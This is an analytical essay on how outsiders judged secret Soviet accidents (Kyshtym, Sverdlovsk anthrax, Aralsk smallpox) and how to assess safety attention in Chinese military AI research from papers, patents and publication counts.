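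The analysis started with the reactors. Hanford pumped river water through its reactors, held it for a few hours and returned it to the Columbia. If the Soviet plant did the same, its water went into the Techa, a river with about a thousandth of the Columbia's flow. Informants had reported that the Techa was dangerously radioactive by 1953 or 1954. Maps supported the idea. Two large new lakes had appeared in the valley by 1973, along with dams and canals that kept clean water away from the contaminated part.

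The chemical plant, which dissolved used fuel in acid, came next. An informant described a chimney 150 metres high, with yellowish smoke that killed trees and grass up to 20 kilometres away. Soran and Stillman concluded that acid rain could account for the "dead" land Tumerman had seen.

Soran and Stillman stopped using Hanford as a model when they considered the plant's waste. Hanford kept its most radioactive waste in underground steel tanks. They thought that Stalin's pressure for a bomb and the Soviet state's disregard for its citizens might have led the plant to pour liquid waste into a dry lake bed, from which spring winds could later have blown contaminated clay.

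Soran and Stillman explained each of the remaining rumours of a disaster separately. In their account, officials had burned the farmhouses so that villagers would not return to a poisoned river. The "volcano" may have been blasting for a reactor's foundations, and a Copenhagen newspaper's 1958 report of a "catastrophic accident" may have concerned a failed weapons test. They judged that "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor" and made worse by sloppy practice, was more probable than a great accident. Each explanation is plausible, but their conclusion requires all of them to be true, which is much less likely, and acid rain cannot explain strontium-90 in a lake.

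They came surprisingly close to the truth. They wrote that if the Soviets had used ammonium nitrate, the drying waste could have exploded like fertiliser, which would be a chemical explosion of nuclear waste. But they reached this idea by supposing that Soviet spies had heard of ammonium nitrate that Hanford had bought and never used, and they left the idea out of their conclusions.

Their study did little to settle the cause of the accident. *Russian Kyshtym incident* (1982), by a Vanderbilt University author in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, rejected the acid-rain explanation, and the journal's editor listed five rival accounts of the cause.

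### The estimates and the facts

The Soviet government admitted the accident on 16 June 1989 and sent a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency the next month, according to the Japanese nuclear encyclopedia ATOMICA. The agency circulated the report as *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals* (IAEA).

Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995) describe the accident in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*. The plant kept its waste in steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres, with cooling equipment that nobody could repair once it failed. When the cooling failed on one tank in 1956, specialists at the plant wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without it. Staff went on adding waste until April 1957, as Johnston notes in *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*. The water evaporated and left explosive nitrates and acetates, which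 blew up on 29 September 1957 with the force of 5 to 10 tonnes of TNT. Kabakchi and colleagues blame a spark from a faulty instrument, while Akleyev and colleagues describe the salts overheating to about 350°C.

The next table compares the estimates with what Soviet and Russian sources have disclosed since 1989.

| Source | Date | Cause | Release | Area | People evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
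| Medvedev, in the 1976 article and later work | 1958, later 1957–58 | Explosion of buried waste, which he blamed on nuclear reactions | At least 50 million curies, as Kabakchi and colleagues report his estimate | Probably over 2,600 km² | Many villages and towns, no figure |
| Stratton and colleagues, 1979 | No accident date | Possibly fallout from weapons tests | Much smaller than Medvedev thought, if any | No figure | No figure |
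| Trabalka and colleagues, 1980 | Winter 1957–58 | Probably a chemical explosion of high-level waste | 100,000 to 1,000,000 curies of strontium-90 | 25–100 km² heavily contaminated, possibly over 1,000 km² in all | Everyone in an area of 100–1,000 km², no figure |
| Soran and Stillman, 1982 | No single date, from the late 1940s on | Reactor water, chimney gases and open waste ponds | No figure | The Techa valley, no figure | Farming villages, no figure |
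| Disclosures since 1989 | 29 September 1957 | Chemical explosion in an uncooled waste tank | 20 million curies, of which 2 million drifted away, including about 54,000 of strontium-90 | About 1,000 km² in the 1989 account, up to 23,000 km² counting light contamination | About 600 within ten days, over 10,000 in 18 months |

The figure of about 1,000 square kilometres comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Estimates of the contaminated area are hard to compare because each depends on the level of contamination used as the cutoff. Johnston gives 560 square kilometres above 2 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre and 50 square kilometres above 200 curies. The smaller area falls within Oak Ridge's range for heavy contamination.

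The plume that drifted away carried 54,000 curies of strontium-90, but about 90% of the release fell close to the tank. If the waste there had the same composition, the explosion released about 540,000 curies of strontium-90 in total, near the middle of Oak Ridge's range. The Oak Ridge team also guessed correctly that only a small part had become airborne.

The number of deaths remains in dispute. The official news agency Tass said in 1989 that the explosion had killed nobody, according to Deseret News' *USSR Admits '57 N-Blast at Weapons Plant*, and Johnston lists no confirmed casualties. *Report of Foreign Travel of John R. Trabalka* (1990) recommends scepticism. Trabalka, of Oak Ridge, learned at a 1990 conference that farm animals had been dying of acute radiation sickness while the authorities were still moving people out, yet Soviet scientists put the human doses at only 5–10% of the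 animals'. He also noted that soil samples and an older secret Soviet report showed too much caesium to fit the official account. Either the plant had other releases that it never reported, or the figures for 1957 were wrong. Even in this known case, analysts are checking their estimates against a record that may still be incomplete.

### Wrong about the accident, right about the practice

Soran and Stillman were wrong about the explosion but right that the plant was careless. Trabalka reports that it discharged about 3 million curies into the Techa between 1949 and 1951. It also used an open reservoir, Karachay, which held 120 million curies and released some into the air, so the waste pond that Soran and Stillman imagined had a real counterpart. In an essay on the Environment & Society Portal, Thomas Rabl writes that 17,245 workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and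 1958.

They went wrong in how they joined the two conclusions. They argued that the Soviets had contaminated the valley "without any help from such a catastrophe", treating everyday carelessness as evidence against a great accident when it was evidence for one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless plant has a 20% chance of a major explosion in ten years and a careful one 2%. An explosion is then ten times more likely at the careless plant. Carelessness can explain some of the contamination without an explosion, but it can't explain strontium scattered across forests far from the river.

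Inferring careless practice from an accident requires equal caution, because an accident alone is only modest evidence about a plant's routine. Britain had a serious accident at its Windscale plutonium reactor in October 1957, within weeks of the Soviet explosion. The Kyshtym explosion is so damning because the staff left the tank without cooling for more than a year, which outsiders learned only after 1989. Until then, the polluted river was better evidence of the plant's practice than the explosion was. An analyst who wants to know both whether an accident happened and how carefully a program works should estimate each separately, then consider how far one bears on the other.

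The Hanford analogy failed in a similar way. It was a fairly good guide to the Soviet plant's equipment but a poor guide to how the plant was run. Like Hanford, the plant discharged reactor water into a river and had underground steel tanks for high-level waste. Soran and Stillman would have predicted the tanks if they had kept to the analogy, but they assumed the Soviets were too careless to have built any. Myers assumed that because the Soviets had tanks, they also met American standards of care.

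### What Western intelligence already knew

The CIA had heard of the accident long before Medvedev wrote about it. A March 1959 report in the NRC's file describes an accident at an atomic plant near Kasli in the winter of 1957. Shops in the nearby city of Kamensk-Uralskiy closed, and two days later trains and trucks brought in fresh food. People were frightened, and angry at the leading citizens who wore radiation counters that others could not get. The source of a 1961 report had heard that an explosion wrecked part of the Kyshtym plant in March 1958, but could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical. He also knew of villages that the authorities had burned down.

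The CIA released these reports in November 1977, after a request by Richard Pollock of the anti-nuclear group Critical Mass. The agency listed 15 other documents that it withheld. Rabl writes that informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960, and that it kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about Hanford. But the released reports give the wrong season or month and don't identify the cause.

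Secret information did not lead to better judgement, either. Myers told Udall that the Department of Energy had known about the accident described in the CIA reports for some time before their release, and had reviewed the reports carefully. The department still thought a waste explosion was impossible. The Oak Ridge team came much closer to the cause by reading ecology journals.

### Why this case was favourable

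Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so scientists could still measure the contamination a decade after the accident, and foreigners could check the soil in 1990. Few AI accidents would leave such lasting evidence. The physics is also the same everywhere, so isotope ratios are informative whatever the habits of the country that produced them.

Soviet ecologists wanted to publish because they had a unique place to study and their careers depended on it. Censors removed the location from their papers but left the measurements. Researchers in other fields did not have the same freedom. A 1983 Vanderbilt study, *Search of the Russian scientific literature*, looked for medical accounts of people injured by the accident and found only reports of what seemed to be typical overdoses from work or treatment. It concluded that the data were evidently secret. An analyst who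 read only the medical journals would have found no trace of the accident.

The accident also affected too many people to hide completely. Thousands of villagers moved, a public road crossed the empty land, and a few of those who knew something eventually emigrated. Medvedev was one of them, and he might never have known where to start if he hadn't remembered which colleagues had gone to the secret stations. But 19 years passed before he wrote his article, and 23 before Oak Ridge published a good estimate. That is too slow for anyone who has to judge a program while it is running.

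## Checking the method on a second case: the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, rarely, by inhaling the bacterium's tough, dormant spores. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American officials blamed a leak from a military laboratory and accused Moscow of breaking the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The case is a harder test of the method than the explosion near Kyshtym because Soviet authors published articles that supported a false explanation.

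### What outsiders had to go on

The first reports came from emigrants. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. In January 1980 the Frankfurt magazine Possev named the city and described an explosion at a military site in early April, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. An emigrant had told the CIA of only 40 to 60 deaths. At that stage the CIA considered a weapons accident one possible explanation but thought the evidence insufficient.

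The rumours led American analysts to re-examine satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, and of a visit by the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov.

In March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. A few days later, Soviet officials replied that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) reports that Soviet publications then added details. In May two prominent Moscow physicians described the outbreak in a microbiology journal and blamed contaminated animal feed. In September a legal magazine covered the trial of two people for selling the meat.

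The physicians did not give the number of cases, and they mentioned no deaths. These omissions look suspicious, but the Soviet Union did not release even ordinary health statistics at the time, so honest authors might have left the figures out too.

### The same material, two verdicts

The American agencies soon concluded that a weapons agent was involved. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 described the evidence as "though circumstantial, … compelling", partly because the Soviets had relied almost exclusively on military forces to deal with the outbreak. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, which analysts thought too long for inhaled anthrax alone, so they proposed that inhaled spores had killed the first victims and infected meat the later ones.

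Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, examined the intelligence for the government in 1980 and was not convinced. Most of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and he saw no evidence in it of intestinal anthrax, which the agencies needed to explain the later deaths. The same agencies were accusing Soviet allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated. This was a fair reason to trust the agencies less, but it was not evidence about what Compound 19 had done.

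Meselson also gave weight to the fact that an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. This should have counted for almost nothing, because both governments agreed that dozens of people had died of anthrax there, so the professor had missed a large outbreak whatever its cause.

In 1986 Meselson met the Soviet physicians in Moscow, and in 1988 three of them toured the United States. They reported 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form, and 64 deaths. They traced the outbreak to 29 tons of bone meal from a plant where workers kept no record of sterilisation times and moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrow. They showed autopsy photographs of bleeding in the intestines. They said only one child had fallen ill because families kept scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and schools served inspected meat. Meselson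 judged this detailed account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, but the CIA called it a fabrication.

The detail made the story persuasive, but all of it came from people who had worked on the official response, including the deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, so it was closer to one source than to five. Much of it also fitted both explanations. Roadblocks, for example, could have been meant to keep contaminated meat out of the city or to keep people away from a leak. Ustinov's visit was better evidence of a leak, since a defence minister would have little reason to travel because of contaminated meat.

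The order of events could also have distinguished between the explanations. If meat was the cause, animals must have fallen ill before people. The physicians dated the first sick animal to 29 March and the first patients to 4 April, but Meselson had no independent records to check these dates against and kept asking to visit the city.

### The tissue, the map and the wind

Russian newspapers began to question the official story in 1990. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from a weapons site. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted it. But the head of Yeltsin's own committee on biological disarmament then expressed doubt.

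The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the pathologists who did the autopsies still had notes on 42 victims and some preserved tissue. Anthrax toxin spreads through the blood, so symptoms are much the same whether patients ate or inhaled the spores. Tissue from between the lungs is more informative, and it had the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. In April 1993 Meselson himself reported, in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, that the victims had inhaled the spores.

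Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Science, 1994), he, Guillemin and colleagues had to reconstruct the list of victims. They started with 68 names that the Russian government had taken from KGB files to compensate families. They compared these with gravestones, pathologists' notes and hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

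The team then worked out where people had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77. Of these, 57 had been in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived there.

Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere helped to fix the date. All five had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes started on the morning of Monday 2 April, which one family confirmed from a diary, and the men went home each evening. The first victims fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport, which the team obtained from an archive in Colorado, show that the wind blew along the strip only once in that interval, for most of the day on 2 April. It seldom blew that way again that month.

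Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The earliest confirmed animal cases were two sheep that died on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill. Tainted meat would be very unlikely to produce a narrow line of human and sheep cases running downwind from a germ laboratory, though it might produce a cluster of victims around a market.

The map also explained the length of the epidemic. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, so the agencies had not needed a second wave of deaths from meat to explain the later cases.

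| Question | US intelligence in the 1980s | Soviet physicians in 1988 | Evidence after 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did people catch it? | From spores in the air, then from meat | From meat and sick animals | From spores in the air |
| How many died? | Reports from 40 to 2,000 | 64 | At least 66 |
| Who ran the response? | Almost entirely the military | Civilian doctors | Civilians, with little or no military help |
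| How much escaped? | Up to 10 kilograms or more | Nothing | From a few milligrams to nearly a gram, still in dispute |

The Soviet physicians reported a nearly correct number of deaths but the wrong cause. The American agencies identified the cause correctly, though one of their main arguments, based on the military response, was mistaken. The death toll may be higher than the table suggests. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that witnesses put it at about 105.

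Meselson and colleagues had the true explanation but could not say why none of the inhalation patients was under 24. The false story could explain this. People who invent an explanation can fit it to every awkward fact, so an analyst should not reject an explanation just because it leaves one or two facts unexplained.

### What the laboratory was doing

The map could not show whether Compound 19 was making weapons or doing defensive research, which the treaty allows. The argument depended on how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated the amount from a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the workers had caught the disease. If people differ greatly in susceptibility, nine spores each could kill 2% of them, and the release would have been a few milligrams. It would have been about 150 times larger if everyone is equally susceptible and the typical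 lethal dose is higher. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said he and other experts "hooted" at these figures.

But the amount that escaped is a poor guide to the amount in the building, since a large plant can have a small leak. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) provides better evidence. It reports that in 1988 the military took anthrax made in Sverdlovsk to Vozrozhdeniye Island, a weapons test site in the Aral Sea. Workers mixed it with bleach in 250-litre containers and buried it in 13 pits, where some of the spores survived. A vaccine laboratory would not need such quantities. Yet in 1998 a Russian general still maintained that the Sverdlovsk site had held only a few ampoules in 1979.

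In the usual account, staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, did not replace it, and ran the machines for several hours. The response was worse practice than the mistake. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what had happened. Yeltsin said he had believed the authorities were scrapping the production facilities, but that they had simply moved the laboratories to another region.

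### What the defectors added

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet program, defected to Britain. Kanatjan Alibekov, now Ken Alibek, followed in 1992 and went to the United States. He had been first deputy director of Biopreparat, a network of some 40 sites disguised as a pharmaceutical enterprise. Western governments learned from the two men that the program was far larger than they had alleged. About 60,000 people worked in it by the late 1980s. Tucker and Zilinskas conclude that American intelligence first heard of the smallpox work from Pasechnik, when Soviet scientists had already been developing the virus as a weapon for at least 20 years.

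Other evidence supports what the defectors said about the program's existence and scale. Yeltsin acknowledged in April 1992 that the program had broken the treaty for some 20 years. The National Security Archive has published an account of the program based on papers that a Central Committee official kept. In 1995 an American team visited a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

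Some of Alibek's figures are harder to confirm. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War* he said that Sverdlovsk had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax weapons, and he told PBS that another site held about 20 tons of smallpox. The burial pits make large-scale anthrax production credible, but they are not evidence for the smallpox figure. He also had no first-hand knowledge of the Sverdlovsk accident. Jeanne Guillemin, the sociologist who ran the interviews for Meselson's study, noted in a letter to The New York Review of Books that his account rested on rumour and a conversation with a colleague. His testimony is therefore good evidence about the organisation he helped to run, but much weaker evidence about a leak at a military site outside it.

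### The assumption that Moscow had stopped

President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, and both countries signed the treaty in 1972. The Soviet leadership ordered a large expansion of its own program at about the time it signed, though many in the West assumed that Moscow had stopped as well.

The assumption lasted a long time among scientists. In 1988 the Federation of American Scientists, which published Meselson's article, wrote that the evidence for Soviet violations was "largely discredited". Meselson himself thought the Soviets could end concern about the Sverdlovsk laboratory's current work by opening it to foreign scientists. The US government was more suspicious but had little evidence. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found no firm evidence in them of an offensive program, which by then had existed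 for decades. In Urban (1993), a Russian deputy foreign minister called the program "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union".

The treaty had no effective means of checking compliance, so a government that meant to break it would still have been willing to sign. The Soviet signature was therefore very weak evidence that the work had stopped.

### Smallpox at Aralsk

An earlier accident stayed hidden for three decades. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a town on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. Officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in under two weeks and halted almost all transport, but they did not tell the World Health Organization. Tucker and Zilinskas found no sign that American intelligence noticed the outbreak.

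In late 2001 a Kazakh scientist gave American researchers the secret official report. The report suggested that the first patient, a young fisheries scientist on a research ship, had caught smallpox in a port, and gave 6 August as the date she fell ill. But smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to develop, and the ship had made its first stop only eight days earlier, on 29 July. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories, noticed the mismatch and telephoned her. She told him that the crew had not let women go ashore and that she had fallen ill on 11 or 12 August. That would put her infection at about 30 July, when the ship was probably south of Vozrozhdeniye Island, downwind of the weapons tests. Her brother fell ill on 27 August, which fits the date she gave better than the one in the report.

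Burgasov, the official who had defended the meat story, told a Russian newspaper in 2001 that the military had exploded 400 grams of a smallpox preparation on the island and that the ship had come within 15 kilometres. Alibek mentioned the interview to a congressional committee that December, but, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), nobody paid attention until the Soviet report surfaced.

A weapons test is the most likely source, but the evidence is weaker than it is for Sverdlovsk. It depends on one woman's memory after 31 years and on an official who wrongly said that everyone she infected had died. She could also have caught the disease from a source that the authorities never recorded.

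### Why the journals misled readers this time

The Soviet ecology papers on Kyshtym gave readers real measurements. Only a few articles on Sverdlovsk came out in 1980, and people who had worked on the official response wrote the medical one. That article appeared within two months of the American embassy's question and contained almost no figures that a foreigner could check.

The story gave a false cause for the deaths, but much of the rest was true. Sheep had died of anthrax, the disease was common in the region, and officials had confiscated meat. An analyst could have confirmed each of these facts and become more confident in the wrong explanation. Soviet papers on anthrax in livestock would not have helped, because readers would expect to find them whether or not the laboratory had leaked.

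Outside analysts could not get at the tissue, the graves or the relatives' memories until the Soviet state collapsed, but they could get the wind records. By January 1980 Possev had published the date of the first cases, and a US Defense Intelligence Agency report that March mentioned that many victims worked in a ceramics factory near the military site. With a map and the airport's weather data, an analyst could have found that the wind blew from the site towards the factory two days before the first patients reached hospital.

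## Reading research papers and patents

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, an expert on nuclear fission (the splitting of heavy atoms), searched the journals to catch up on the subject. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. Concluding from this that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, he wrote to Stalin to say so and to argue that the Soviet Union needed its own project.

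Flerov was right about the Americans, whose physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back fission papers. Germany also had a project, but it was small and never came near a bomb, so Flerov could not tell a huge effort from a minor one by reading the journals. The Kremlin also had better evidence than his letter. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*, Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American projects soon after the German invasion of June 1941.

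### What a publication gap can show

A gap in publications is informative only if papers would otherwise have appeared. If papers on a topic come out at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−n), where n is the number expected. An institute that normally publishes two papers a year on a topic will publish none for two years by chance about 2% of the time (e^−4). One that normally publishes a paper every two years will do so 37% of the time (e^−1). Fission was among the busiest subjects in physics after its discovery in 1938, so Flerov could rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

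He could also rule out most innocent causes, because physicists in several countries were unlikely to lose interest in the same subject at once. An outsider who watches a single PLA institute has less evidence. If the institute stops publishing on how to test uncrewed vehicles, its engineers may have begun secret trials of a real weapon, or it may have closed the test group. Secret trials would be good news about safety practice and a closed test group would be bad news, but both would leave the same gap in the publications.

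When an institute's papers on testing stop, the analyst can check whether the same engineers still publish. Engineers who have only changed subject go on publishing, whereas the Soviet radioecologists whom Medvedev knew disappeared from the journals altogether. The analyst can also count the institute's papers on other subjects. If those stopped at the same time, the cause is more likely to be a new censorship rule or a fault in the database than anything to do with testing.

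### Coding the papers that do appear

The analyst usually has papers to read and must judge how much attention their authors give to safety. Before collecting any papers, the analyst fixes a list of institutions. For China it might include the National University of Defense Technology, the Academy of Military Sciences, the Army Engineering University and civilian universities with close ties to the weapons industry. The analyst then collects their AI papers for a set period and draws a random sample. Two readers mark each paper for four features.

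| Feature | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A trial in conditions the system would meet in use, with results | A score on a standard set of images |
| Robustness | Performance under jamming, camouflage, bad weather or false inputs | Protection of the model against theft |
| Failure analysis | An account of when and why the system goes wrong | A closing remark that more work is needed |
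| Human control | A described means for a person to approve, override or stop an action | A statement that people remain in charge |

These rules are easier to apply to some papers than others. Chinese defence researchers warned in 2026 that generative models trained on too little real data can collapse into ever poorer output, according to Meta-Defense's *Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers* (2026). That warning is plainly failure analysis. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defense Technology is harder to classify. It is about shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that the drone could help with targeting decisions even when its communication link failed. This could count as robustness, but a broken link also cuts off the person who would supervise the drone, so the paper should probably get a mark for robustness and a note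 under human control.

The two readers should work separately and then compare. Raw agreement overstates their consistency when a feature is rare. If each marks 5% of papers at random, they will agree on 90.5% of papers by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Readers who agree on 92% of papers would score only about 0.16 out of 1, and would need to rewrite their definitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, went through several such rounds with CSET's staff before settling what counts as an AI safety paper, because the field has no agreed definition.

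The final step is to compare the share of marked papers with the share in a foreign set, matched by subject, year and type of institution. Type matters because universities and public institutes form the backbone of AI research in mainland China, while companies play a wider role in the United States, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). A PLA university is therefore best compared with the Naval Postgraduate School or the Air Force Research Laboratory, since a comparison with Google would mostly reflect the difference between military institutions and companies. Even this match is imperfect, because the Pentagon restricts many of its technical reports to government agencies and contractors. A Russian set would have the same problem, and fewer outsiders have tried to build one.

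Gaps between small samples of papers can easily arise by chance. Suppose that 12 of 200 PLA papers (6%) and 20 of 200 American papers (10%) discuss robustness. If the true shares were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Even a real gap would be evidence of what researchers believe rather than what they do.

### Errors from keywords

Keyword searches are quicker than reading, but they go wrong in predictable ways. *Anquan* is ambiguous, and Chinese authors use *da moxing* (大模型), "large model", for many kinds of AI. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), the security company Recorded Future's study of how the PLA uses generative AI, counted a "large model" as generative only when something else in the document confirmed it.

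A search for "model security" would also pick up a January 2026 paper from the Army Engineering University. It examines how a rival could copy a model's abilities without access to its internal parameters, and proposes ways to hide the logic that a model's answers reveal. This protects the army's model from rivals but does not protect anyone the model might harm.

Software that classifies papers can flag more papers wrongly than correctly because safety papers are rare, the same problem as with the cancer test described earlier. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of safety papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 1,000 AI papers, it will find 16 of the 20 safety papers and wrongly flag about 20 others, so over half of the papers it flags are not about safety. ETO warns that its classifier produces false positives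 and treats its totals as estimates.

### Errors from affiliations

Some papers list no institution. Others list one that obscures who is behind the work, such as a PLA unit known only by a five-digit number, or a civilian university whose main customers make weapons. Military and civilian researchers also often write papers together. For example, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities wrote one well-known 2024 paper. A count of military papers therefore depends on whether one military author is enough for a paper to qualify.

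ETO's own figures show how much this can matter. For 2018 to 2023, it found about 45,000 safety articles, of which about 13,500 (30%) had an American author. For 2019 to 2024, it lists only 11,829 American articles (21%). American output grew over those years, so the later window should have held more articles. The number probably fell because ETO changed its data between the two editions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliations and a revised classification of fields. An analyst who compared the two editions would have wrongly concluded that American safety research had declined.

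### Errors from restricted databases

CNKI, the Chinese journal database, holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’*. South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reports that about 40% of its subscription material appears nowhere else. From 1 April 2023, foreign users could no longer download the full text of theses, conference papers, patents or statistics. China's internet regulator had imposed new rules on those categories, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). The main journal collection stayed largely open. Bresnick's copy of CNKI dates from two days before the restrictions began.

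Most of the material came back within about a year. East View (2023), CNKI's distributor in North America and Britain, later updated its notice to list master's theses, doctoral dissertations and conference papers as available again by April 2024. Theses in the humanities, social sciences and economics had reopened first, for testing in March.

The loss of theses was serious for this purpose because a student has room to describe a failed test that a journal article would leave out. A count of Chinese papers on weapons testing would also have fallen in late 2023 for reasons unrelated to weapons testing. An analyst can guard against this kind of error by recording the date and place of every search, saving the results, and running a second search on a non-sensitive subject such as bridge design. If papers on bridge design disappear too, the database has changed.

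### Recent counts, and the missing soldiers

ETO's latest figures cover articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author from the country in question.

| Country | AI safety articles | Share of world total | Share of the most cited | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 119% |

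Russia is not among the top ten countries. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles of any institution, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494.

The raw totals partly reflect how much AI research each country does, so a crude correction is to divide them by output in a neighbouring field. ETO counts roughly 23,000 articles on autonomy (self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines), with China at 19% and the United States at 18%. By this measure, American authors wrote nearly three safety articles for each one on autonomy, and Chinese authors wrote about one and a half. That is a real difference in emphasis, at least in English, but ETO leaves out papers that appeared only in Chinese, which are the ones a PLA engineer is most likely to write.

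The Chinese figures have also changed since 2024. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, counts a narrower set of papers, on the risks of the most advanced models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 a month. Concordia AI counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly counts vary because papers cluster around conference deadlines, but that alone can't explain a nearly fourfold rise in two years. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten.

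Military groups hardly appear in these rankings, and no military university is among ETO's ten most productive institutions. This is weak evidence that they neglect safety, because reaching ETO's list takes over 300 English-language articles, and a paper on whether a drone mistakes a bus for a tank would probably fall outside Concordia AI's subject.

The same institutions are easy to find in searches for capability research. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them gathered by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The Citizen published the results in *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. The documents describe distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the output of a stronger one. Reuters and Cheung chose papers because they involved distillation, so this collection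 can't be used to estimate what share of PLA research concerns safety.

### A military paper built on GPT-3.5

One of those papers, from 2025, came from PLA Unit 96941, which Reuters describes as a military intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing. The researchers wanted a model that could work with sensitive military source code. They wrote that security concerns prevented the direct use of commercial models on classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and designed that model to run inside military networks.

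This is a real safeguard, and it belongs under containment and security because it keeps secrets from getting out. It is unclear from Reuters' account whether any of the code sent to GPT-3.5 was sensitive, but if it was, the safeguard had already failed.

A model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries will also learn its mistakes, so a careful team would check a sample of summaries against the code and report the error rate. Reuters mentions no such check, but its reporters were looking for use of American models and would probably have left out error rates, so the omission is very weak evidence that the team skipped the check. Someone with the full paper could find out in an hour. Anthropic also told Reuters that a distilled model may lose the original's safety protections.

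The 2024 paper by the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities, which adapted Meta's Llama model for open-source intelligence, seems to show more concern for accuracy. Haver reports that the researchers thought current language models made things up too often to be used directly in such work. But they were presenting their own specialised model, which they claimed could support command decisions, so the warning could reflect either caution or a wish to promote their model.

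### What a patent shows

A patent application shows that a named applicant had worked out a method well enough to describe it by a certain date. In December 2024, a state-owned research institute in China's defence industry applied to patent a way of training a military language model on five kinds of intelligence, including satellite imagery and reports from human informants. Haver, who found the application, writes that the model's designers wanted it to support every stage of intelligence work.

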